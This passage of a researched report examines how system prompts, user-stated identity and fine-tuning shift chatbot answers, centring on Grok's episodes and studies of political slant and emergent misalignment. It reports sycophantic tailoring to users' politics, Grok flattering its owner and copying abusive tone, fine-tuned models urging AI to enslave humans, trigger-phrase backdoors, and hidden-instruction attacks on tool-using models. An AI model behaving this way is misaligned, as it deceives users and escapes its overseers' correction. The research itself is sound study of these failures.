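A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across the 50 audiences from the highest, then averaged these differences. A model that described centrists the same way to every audience would score zero for centrists. The table gives the average when the identity was in the system prompt minus the average when it was in the user's message.

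| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists claim to be moderate but "serve to maintain the status quo". For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists lack the courage to stand up for the nation's values. When the same identities came from the user, it gave both almost the same neutral paragraph. Some models adopted the identity themselves, opening a reply with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro discussed organ transplants in an imitation dialect that nobody had requested.

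The gap reflects both the placement of the instructions and an extra sentence, because only the system-prompt condition also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The experiment still shows that two sentences in a system prompt were enough to change the models' voice without changing their weights.

The effect also appeared in the models' decisions. The researchers gave the models 40 scenarios, such as a shortage of donor organs, and asked them to rank four cases by priority. They compared each ranking with the one the model gave when it had no information about the user. Stating the user's identity in the system prompt changed the rankings more than stating it in the user's message for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the transplant scenario, Gemini swapped the patients it had ranked second and third.

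### How much of a political answer comes from the prompt

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) measured how much the prompt matters compared with the choice of model. It placed political framings in the system prompts of several models and scored their answers on four scales. The framing accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores on economic questions, 92 percent on diplomatic questions, 93 percent on questions about society and 96 percent on questions about government. The choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent on every scale.

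The researchers acknowledge that the large figures partly result from their design, because they chose framings that covered the whole political range. Milder instructions would have explained less. The small figure for the models is more informative, since a model that held firmly to its own positions or refused to adopt the framings would have stood out. The models refused only 1.19 percent of requests, even when the prompt explicitly allowed refusal. They differed more in how they responded to particular framings than in their average position, so the same instruction may shift one company's model further than another's.

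A persona in the system prompt appears to have a similar effect. In a 2026 study cited by Timoneda, Bućan and colleagues found that the persona, not the model, determined the answer.

These experiments used prompts designed to produce a slant. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested a simple instruction to be neutral. They collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, including xAI, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. They showed pairs of answers, without naming the models, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments of political slant. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning toward Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The instruction reduced the perceived slant, particularly among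 Republicans.

The instruction apparently worked by making the models write more ambivalently. Readers judged the result fairer, but this doesn't show that it was more accurate. An instruction to be neutral could make a model wrongly hedge on a question with a factual answer.

An instruction about style can also change the politics of an answer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the Washington Post's test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a system prompt that included the 30-word limit, about 80 percent of the answers gave only a left-leaning position. The share was 62 percent without the word limit and 34 percent with no system prompt. These are one person's figures, and nobody appears to have checked them independently, but they suggest that a company could unintentionally shift its chatbot's apparent politics by asking for shorter replies.

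Text in the conversation can have as strong an effect as the system prompt. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel put 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans to six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a system prompt. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the request began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent.

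The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised the share only to between 85 and 93 percent. One reason may be that the models already assumed a liberal questioner. Even without an introduction, 75 percent of the time they named the answer Democrats prefer when the researchers asked which one the person wanted to hear. An introduction from a university researcher studying AI changed the results by at most five points for any model, so the large shift came from the political identity, not from the extra sentence.

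The wording of a question also affects the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) changed the politically loaded terms in each question without changing its substance. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are a familiar American example of such a pair. The answers moved toward the side whose vocabulary the question used, and some models' answers switched sides. All seven models in the main analysis also moved toward political assumptions built into a question. On X, users often ask Grok to settle an argument they are already having, and few questions are worded neutrally.

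### Grok's imitation of its users

These laboratory tests used invented conversations, but *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 public threads in which @grok took part between March and early October 2025, about 1.1 million posts. Detoxify, software that detects abusive language, flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 percent: 150 as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insulting and 36 as sexually explicit.

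Three people then read all 366 to see what had led to them. They found that Grok rarely became abusive unprompted. In some threads, the user had asked it to play a character. One person asked Grok to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal into English with curse words, in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and it did. Research on ChatGPT had already linked assigned personas to toxic language in 2023.

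In other threads, nobody gave an instruction about style, and Grok copied the user's tone. One user swore at it and used a slur while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok also used profanity in its reply, but still explained that heat changes the proteins in the muscle.

Grok did not always imitate hostile users. Another user called it an "unsouled machine" and asked how a cartoon heroine would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. Grok stayed friendly, described the heroine's courage and objected to the phrase.

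The dataset also shows that Grok copied its users' tone long before the old instructions returned on 7 July. One insulting reply refers to 17 March 2025 as "today". An earlier version of the instruction to match a post's tone might have been active then, or the model might have tended to do this anyway. Either explanation is possible because the dataset contains posts but not the prompts behind them.

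It also cannot show that a user's rudeness caused a rude reply. People who swear at Grok may also ask different questions, in different threads, than polite people do. An experimenter would send Grok the same question in both tones, but public posts contain no such pairs. The annotators also read only the replies that the software had flagged, so they could not tell how often hostile users received polite answers. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much a hostile message raises the risk of an abusive reply.

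Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of 0.09 percent is probably too low, because X may have removed the worst replies before they collected them. The software flagged no attacks on a person's identity, even though the period covers 8 July. Deletion may explain this, or the software may have missed remarks such as "every damn time", which contains no abusive word. The researchers also collected about half as many conversations per day in July as in most other months. They released only the posts' identification numbers, so nobody can use the dataset to recover a post that has since disappeared.

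### Instructions that do not work

A system prompt makes some responses more likely and others less likely, so a model can still act against it. In February 2025, Grok named Musk as a spreader of disinformation even though its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that made that claim.

Instructions interfere with each other. Mu and colleagues added between one and twenty rules to the prompt for a text adventure game. Each rule required a certain response in a certain situation. The models could follow a few rules reasonably well, but their success rate fell toward zero as the number of rules rose. None of the users in this test tried to break the rules. The real prompts the researchers had collected averaged 5.1 such rules.

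Long conversations also weaken instructions. The researchers filled conversations with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, and checked whether the model still followed its system prompt. It failed more often as the number of examples grew, provided they were spread over many messages. Putting them all in a single long message distracted the model less. In terms of the formula, the conversation grows while the system prompt stays the same length, and each earlier reply that strayed from the prompt makes another more likely.

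These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Even then, OpenAI's o3 mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, was much better than GPT-4o at finding the relevant rule in a long text. Its advantage was smaller on tests where the user contradicted the rules.

A political instruction can also have little effect. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing political consultant, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Most models, including GPT-4.1, gave nearly the same answers in both roles. Adding a list of positions on nine topics, such as immigration and vaccine mandates, made little difference. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Google's small Gemma 2, whose answers shifted a lot.

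The researchers then left the role out and put four political questions, already answered from the left or the right, into the user's message as examples. This shifted the models' answers further than the role had, especially on economic questions and with larger and newer models. The examples may have had more effect because they give more detail about how the speaker talks than the label "right-wing" does.

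This result seems to contradict the studies in which framing explained about nine-tenths of the variation. Much of the difference probably comes from the models, since eight of those Bianchi and colleagues tested were small enough to run on a local computer. The form of the question may also matter, because a yes-or-no answer can't show the changes of emphasis and tone that made Claude's descriptions of centrists so different.

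The effect of prompting varies by model and topic. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about 24 political issues directly and then in four other ways, including in another language. Mistral, a French model, changed its position on 19 of the 24. Grok 3 mini, a smaller relative of the model behind @grok in mid-2025, changed its positions the least. No model changed its position on the oppression of Palestinians or the blockade of Qatar under any method.

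## What does fine-tuning change that a prompt does not?

The same kinds of prompts shifted Mistral's political positions far more than Grok 3 mini's, so the difference came from the models' weights, which only further training can change.

The formula in the previous section left the weights out. With θ (theta) standing for them, it becomes

p_θ(answer | system prompt, conversation)

Editing the prompt changes the text after the bar, while fine-tuning changes θ. In supervised fine-tuning, software gives the model an example, calculates how probable the model finds the desired answer, and adjusts every weight a little to make that answer more probable:

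new θ = old θ + η × gradient of log p_θ(desired answer | system prompt, conversation)

For each weight, the gradient measures how much the answer's log probability would change if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of each update to the weights. Training repeats this update over thousands of examples.

Fine-tuning changes the weights that the model uses in every later calculation. A developer who replaces the system prompt removes the company's instructions but keeps the effects of its fine-tuning. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights undoes the fine-tuning, including any improvements it made.

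Fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects that the training examples never mention, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers.

### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed how far a change made by fine-tuning can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

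The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers to a selected set of questions about 20 percent of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open model.

The result did not appear in the controls, where the model was trained on secure code or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The broad damage therefore depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who did not expect it. The model seems to have learned to write like the kind of assistant who would do that.

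In the previous section's invented example, permission to offend made the model most likely to reply as a provocateur in a hostile thread. Betley's training appears to have made a similar change in the weights, so it applied to every conversation.

The researchers also trained the model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a company that tested it without the phrase would have missed the misalignment.

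### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside the network. They first showed that it also appears after training on other synthetic datasets, after reinforcement learning on models that reason step by step, and in models without safety training.

A model represents each token of text it processes as a long list of numbers called an activation. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the passages that activate it most. Wang and colleagues compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that they called "misaligned persona" features. One of these,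 a toxic persona feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it.

The researchers then fine-tuned a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples, and this restored its normal behavior. That so few examples were enough suggests that the malicious character was already in the model from pretraining, and that the bad examples had strengthened it rather than created it.

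*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning four models with published weights on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get around a model's safety rules. It also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

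To test whether these features cause the behavior, the researchers steered the models, which means adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activation as the model works:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Steering a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering misaligned models brought their rate of such answers almost back to its original level. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

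Removing such stories from the pretraining data may not be enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues on four models, each pretrained on a different set of data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been the least misaligned beforehand.

### Replications and limits

Emergent misalignment is less common than the first result suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two. The cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. Severity rose with model size (correlation 0.67), so a company that first tested its fine-tuning on a small model could miss the problem.

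The same study found that models mastered the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 percent of the task performance. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model but do not give them copies saved partway through training. A lower learning rate, which does not require those copies, removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the performance.

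These remedies may hide the behavior without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reviews several such results. In one replication, early stopping removed the effect from one model but only suppressed it in another. Three mitigations used in production reduced the misalignment, but particular contexts, some of them harmless, still triggered it. In the review's interpretation, OpenAI's results also lean toward suppression where the corrective examples came from a different subject than the bad ones.

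Inoculation prompting combines fine-tuning with a prompt. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, so that the model associates the behavior with the instruction. They leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Betley's security-class control worked on a similar principle. Users can still draw the behavior out of models trained this way. In one study, which did not involve emergent misalignment, the method made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behavior.

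*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on quick repairs of misaligned models. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to cure models that had been made misaligned, but the cure depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Evening out the lengths without changing the meaning let the models go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This does not refute OpenAI's result, which came from different models and data, but it is a reason to check the length of the corrective examples before calling a model cured.

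*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that misalignment rates also depend on the model that judges the answers, the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, and the choice of questions. A rate can reflect lost skill rather than changed behavior, for example if the judge marks a confused answer as harmful. Models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and a model with a low rate can still have changed a lot in one kind of behavior.

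*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad but uneven damage, and that the model's activations on a question before the fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. If this holds up, developers could find some of the weak points before they train.

### Could this have happened to Grok?

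xAI collected "divisive facts" for training and told its tutors to watch for "woke ideology". The experiments suggest one way in which a narrow set of political examples could affect answers on other subjects, since the model might learn the character of a person who posts such claims as well as the claims. Vetter and colleagues found sarcasm among the features that misaligned training strengthens, and xAI wanted Grok to be irreverent. But nobody outside xAI can compare Grok's weights before and after the training, so this remains a hypothesis.

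Ian Bicking, a software developer whom Willison quotes, argued that blaming the July posts on a system prompt was "very credulous", because other models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism" by such an edit. He wrote that even if the prompt had unlocked the behavior, this pointed to a looser approach to safety at xAI. He gave no test results, but his point is fair. How far a bad instruction can push a model depends partly on its training, so xAI's explanation and his can both be right.

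Three other episodes are harder to attribute to an instruction, because none that xAI published called for the behavior.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. This surprised some experts, according to *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press report in The Journal. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, Grok 4 searched X for posts from Musk's account containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Musk's stance then appeared as a source in its reasoning log. The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration, but none when a user asked for the best type of mango.

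The published system prompt did not mention Musk, but it told the model to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" when a controversial question required a search. In *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one commenter wondered whether Grok sometimes misread this phrase. Musk owns the company that makes Grok, so he could count as a stakeholder in what it says. But an instruction to consult all parties does not explain a search of only Musk's account.

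Willison guessed that Grok knew who had made it and reasoned from this that it should turn to Musk. xAI later gave much the same account. His test with a reworded question also supports the guess. When he replaced "who do you" with "who should one", Grok ran three web searches and two searches on X, then wrote a long answer with a comparison table, despite being told to answer in one word. The system prompt presumably stayed the same, so the word "you" probably made the difference. He reported only one run of the reworded question, though, and answers vary between runs.

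Training is therefore the most likely source of the habit. Pretraining would have taught the model who owns xAI, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to look things up before answering. The opinion itself came from search, because the model could not have consulted Musk's latest posts without a search tool. The instruction about stakeholders may have made a search more likely.

On 15 July, xAI added a line about independent analysis to the prompt, and Willison judged it the most relevant change. The line did not remove the old behavior from the model's weights, which may be why xAI also promised to fix the underlying model. Until that fix, anyone using the model without the line could still have seen the old behavior.

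### A surname from the search results

According to xAI's statement, which Willison reproduced, Grok 4 answered that its surname was "MechaHitler" because of a meme it found on the web, so the answer does not show that anyone had trained the model to admire Hitler or told it to use the name.

Training still played a part, because the model searched the web to answer a question about itself and treated the results as true. Grok's earlier posts had become part of the web, so one version's mistakes could reach the next without retraining. Filtering out old posts would not have prevented this, because news stories and jokes about those posts had spread beyond xAI's control.

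xAI's correction told the model to "represent the identity you already know", which sends it back to what it learned in training. xAI later added the words "even when asked", according to Willison, which suggests that users had got around the first version by requesting a search.

### Praise for Musk in November 2025

In November 2025 Grok began posting extravagant praise of Musk on X. In one widely shared reply, it ranked him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions designed to manipulate the model into an absurd answer.

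Some users were certainly looking for absurd answers, and a leading question can produce one. But asking which of two men is fitter does not steer the model toward either one, so provocation explains why people asked such questions better than it explains why Grok chose Musk.

The timing suggests that training played a part. On 17 November xAI published figures showing that its new model, Grok 4.1, was much more sycophantic than Grok 4, meaning that it agreed more often with users who were wrong. Such a model is easier to lead, so Musk's explanation would be partly about training. However, the test measured agreement with the user, not flattery of the company's owner.

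The association behind Grok 4's searches is another possible explanation. A model that treats Musk's opinions as a guide to its own might also tend to rate him highly. Retrieval could have added to this, because X has many posts by Musk and his admirers. The instruction of 15 July would have done little to prevent it, because it concerned Musk's stated beliefs, not opinions about him.

This is the least certain of the three cases. A researcher could have asked the same questions about another famous executive, with search on and off, and through the API without xAI's editorial instructions. Favoritism that persisted across all of those changes would almost certainly have come from the weights.

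### Grok's honesty and sycophancy scores

Developers publish safety scores with each new version of a model, which allows a rougher comparison. xAI measured dishonesty with MASK, the set of questions that pressure a model to lie. The company's main sycophancy test gives the model a question along with a wrong suggestion from the user. In one example, the question asks for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate, which is hydrogen, and the user guesses nitrogen.

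| Version | Date of figures | Dishonesty | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | November 2025 | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | November 2025 | 46% | 23% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | 4% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, on a corrected test | 0.01%, on a new test |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90%, on the corrected test | 0.04%, on the new test |

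Sycophancy rose sharply with Grok 4.1, while dishonesty rose less. On 1,000 questions, a gap of three points could easily arise by chance, but a gap of six rarely would. xAI had designed Grok 4.1 for more natural conversation, and it scored at the top of a test of emotional intelligence. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggested that the model's greater warmth might have made it more sycophantic. If so, training for warmth also increased sycophancy.

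xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) nevertheless reports that honesty training lowered the model's rate of lying and that similar training lowered its sycophancy. Both claims could be true if Grok 4.1 was even worse before that training, but xAI gives no figures from before it.

The comparison also mixes training with prompting. xAI relied mainly on system prompt instructions to reduce dishonesty, sycophancy and political bias in Grok 4, but on training in Grok 4.1, which it tested with whatever prompt was then in use. Adding three sentences to the system prompt had cut Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate by 26 points, so a reworded prompt could account for the whole six-point rise between versions.

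According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, xAI required a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% before release, and Grok 4.1 met that limit by one percentage point.

By xAI's figures, the 2026 versions reversed the trend. *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports lower rates than Grok 4's on both measures. However, xAI had modified MASK by then, and had changed its description of the sycophancy score from a relative change in accuracy to the share of answers that change. It still repeated its old figures for Grok 4, including the 43 percent on MASK from 2025. If xAI did not retest Grok 4, some of the improvement may come from the new methods.

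Results on a second sycophancy test barely changed between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. xAI took real conversations, such as one about UFO sightings, and made two versions of each, giving the user opposite beliefs. The responses differed substantially in 36 percent of pairs for Grok 4, 35 percent for Grok 4.20, and 38 percent when several copies of Grok 4.20 worked together. Grok 4.20 was less likely to accept a wrong fact from a user, but it tailored its discussion of contested subjects to the user's beliefs about as much as Grok 4 did. This fits Timoneda's finding that Grok's position changed with the user's politics.

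xAI thought Grok 4.20's greater honesty might come from better instruction-following. The same improvement had a cost. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, the share of tests in which the model went along with it rose from 16 percent for Grok 4 to 20 percent for Grok 4.1 and 32 percent for Grok 4.20. In another test, attackers hid instructions in the material a model reads while using tools. They succeeded against Grok 4.20 in 33 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent or less for Grok 4.1 and 2 percent for Grok 4 with its protective system prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore change how much power a prompt has over a model, for good instructions and bad ones alike.

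The figures for later models come from different tests. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, so the fall from 27 percent to under 1 percent is weak evidence of how much the model changed. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than Grok 4.5 on the same two tests, though both models' rates are very low.

### Gemini Flash's safety scores

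Google reports how much more or less often each new Gemini model breaks its content rules than the previous one in automated tests, but not the rates themselves. An increase of four percentage points could therefore mean a rise from 1 percent to 5 or from 20 to 24. The table shows the changes for Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line of models. A plus sign means more violations.

| New model | Compared with | Text, in points | Several languages, in points |
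|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash, preview of April 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 |
| 2.5 Flash, general release | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 |

When the request included an image, violations rose by 9.6 points in the 2.5 Flash preview and by 12.9 in the general release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) attributes the increase to training the model to follow instructions better and to answer requests that earlier models had wrongly refused. The score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. In 2024, Google had criticized its own model for refusing too much, and this training pushed toward fewer refusals.

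Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and concluded that nearly all were false alarms or not serious. The real violations mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in creative writing such as historical fiction. Staff outside the development team ran separate tests and found 2.5 Flash about as safe as 2.0 Flash. Google ran both reviews internally and had an interest in the result.

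Later versions reversed the increase. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports fewer violations than 2.5 Flash for text and images, and a change of −10.4 points in unjustified refusals. Google's later cards mark lower scores on this refusal measure as better. If the same is true here, Google reduced both kinds of error at once, and the extra violations of 2025 were not an unavoidable result of making the model more willing to answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports further falls.

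Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published in July, reports that violations fell again for text and in several languages, and did not change for images. The model's tone when refusing got worse by 3.31 points. Google describes 3.6 Flash as based on 3.5 Flash, so this comparison is the closest to a test of further training alone.

Adding up the changes for text from the general release of 2.5 Flash onward puts 3.6 Flash within half a point of 2.0 Flash. This sum is only a rough guide, because Google keeps revising its tests and so warns against comparing figures from different model cards.

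## Did capability stay the same while behavior changed?

Google's safety scores compare models with different weights. In most of the Grok episodes, xAI said or implied that the weights had stayed the same, which may suggest that behavior changed and capability did not. That claim could mean three things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Let A(θ, s) be the score that a model with weights θ gets on a test of skill when system prompt s comes before the questions. Capability is then the highest score that any prompt can bring out:

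capability(θ) = maximum of A(θ, s) over all prompts s

Capability, as defined here, does not depend on the prompt. If the weights did not change, capability stayed the same by definition, so no experiment is needed to show it.

Users get A(θ, s) for the prompt the company is running that day, not that maximum. Editing the prompt can raise or lower A(θ, s), and measuring is the only way to tell whether the chatbot was as useful the day after an edit as the day before.

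Episodes in which the weights stayed the same cannot show that behavior is independent of capability, because capability never varied in them. Independence is a much stronger claim, since it would mean we could predict nothing from a model's capability about how it will behave or how far an instruction can change its behavior.

### The five cases

| Case | What changed | Same weights? | On whose word | Capability scores before and after | How long the behavior lasted |
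|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | An adjustment to show a range of people, in a layer Google did not name | Unknown | Google, which distinguished the app from its underlying models | None published | Three weeks, then no pictures of people for six months |
| Grok, February 2025 | An instruction to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump | Almost certainly | Babuschkin of xAI | None published | Until users pointed it out |
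| Grok, May 2025 | An instruction about a political topic | Almost certainly | xAI | None published | Less than a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update that restored eleven old instructions | Probably, for the 16 hours; unknown for the "improvement" of 4 July | xAI | None published | 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account |
| Grok, November 2025 | Unclear, though a new model, Grok 4.1, came out that month | Probably not | Nobody; Musk blamed manipulative questions | Scores for the new model, none on its praise of Musk | Unclear; many of the replies later disappeared |

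The three Grok cases from February to July best support the claim that capability stayed the same while behavior changed, though the evidence that the weights did not change includes xAI's own statement. The speed of each change also supports that statement. November is a poor example because xAI had begun rolling out Grok 4.1 on 1 November, about three weeks before users noticed the praise. If the new weights caused the praise, capability and behavior changed together.

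In two cases the fix restricted users more than the fault had, and neither fix required new model weights. Google's image model could presumably still draw a person in March 2024, but Gemini app users could not get it to. For a while after 8 July 2025, @grok replied only with images on X, so users there could not get a written answer from it.

### Capability as users met it

Standard skill tests cannot detect a change in a company's prompt. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index of skill tests, runs every model under the same conditions and with the same instructions, which Artificial Analysis writes, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This is a fair way to compare models, but the scores would be the same before and after xAI rewrote @grok's instructions because the tests never include them.

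There are reasons to expect some difference in capability. DALL-E 3 lost accuracy when Wan and colleagues added words about diversity, and Grok 4's virology scores differed between the website and the API. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which giving a model a persona lowered its factual accuracy or substantially changed its performance on reasoning tasks.

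An ordinary instruction probably leaves most of a model's skills intact, but increasing the system prompt's influence enough can suppress them. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) notes that models are notoriously bad at playing characters who know less than they do, because their training pushes them toward correct answers. When the researchers gave the system prompt more weight in computing the output, the models played such characters far better.

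Changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activations can also make it less capable. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) steered the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, toward particular traits at varying strengths. Stronger steering enforced the trait but somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Researchers who use this kind of intervention, as Vetter and colleagues did to make normal models misaligned, therefore have to check that they have changed the model's character and not simply damaged it.

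Only anecdotes are available for the Grok episodes. The reply that began the Steinberg thread was antisemitic, and it also misidentified the woman, whose name tag in the picture showed a different name. Nobody appears to have shown the same picture to the same model under its normal prompt, so it is unclear whether the old instructions caused the mistake.

### Following instructions as a skill

The main objection to separating capability from behavior is that following instructions is itself a capability. A model must understand an instruction about media bias to obey it, and a more capable model may obey it more fully, even if the instruction is bad.

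Bernardelle and colleagues tested this on seven open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, as each of 200,000 invented people. The researchers then added a label, "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian", and measured how far the answers moved. The quiz has an economic axis and a social axis, both running from −10 to +10. The table shows the two model families in which they tested both a small and a large model of the same generation. A positive number is a move to the right or toward authority.

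| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The larger model moved further in the requested direction every time, although on one measure the two Llama models were almost level. When told to be a left-libertarian, the small Qwen model moved to the right on economics, which looks like a failure to understand the label. Two of the other small models made the same mistake, but none of the largest did. The researchers warn that seven models are too few to establish a general law of scale.

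*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found the same pattern in four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The larger versions followed persona prompts more clearly and gained more from a detailed description than from a short one, though the small models, which know less about ideologies, might seem to need the detail more. The paper treats steerability partly as evidence that a model has understood the task.

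xAI's figures for Grok 4.20 point the same way, since the model scored better than Grok 4 on honesty but also went along with more misuse prompts.

Other results fit the objection less well. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave models scenarios in which a right was restricted, along with a prompt that favored either government power or individual rights. The gap between the two sets of answers measures how easily a prompt changes the model's answers. Within the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, that gap was broadly similar at every size. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found an increase in two of those families, so the result depends on the task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was hard to steer in some languages, while Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model, was easy to steer in all three languages that the researchers examined in detail.

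The relationship is hard to see among commercial models. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* measured how far seven of them moved on average, on scales of 0 to 100, when the system prompt gave them a political persona. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max moved about 33 points, GPT-5 moved 31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3 moved 29, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved 26, and DeepSeek V3.1 moved 24. The uncertainty is wide enough that the only meaningful difference is between the top three and the bottom four. Most of the companies do not disclose the sizes of their models, so the researchers could not test the effect of scale.

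How far a model moves is also an imperfect measure of how well it follows instructions. In the same audit, the models moved 52 points under the most extreme economically right-wing persona and 38 under its left-wing counterpart, yet they finished closer to the left-wing target because they had started on the left. A larger model that starts further left could therefore appear to follow right-wing instructions better than it does. This cannot explain all of Bernardelle's results, because the larger models there also moved further toward the left-libertarian corner, where they had less room to move.

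A more extreme persona does not always shift a model further. GPT-5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shifted less under the most radical left-wing economic persona than under a milder version. The audit suggests that such limits may come from the weights. If so, a prompt can shift a model only within the range left open by training, and extending that range requires further training.

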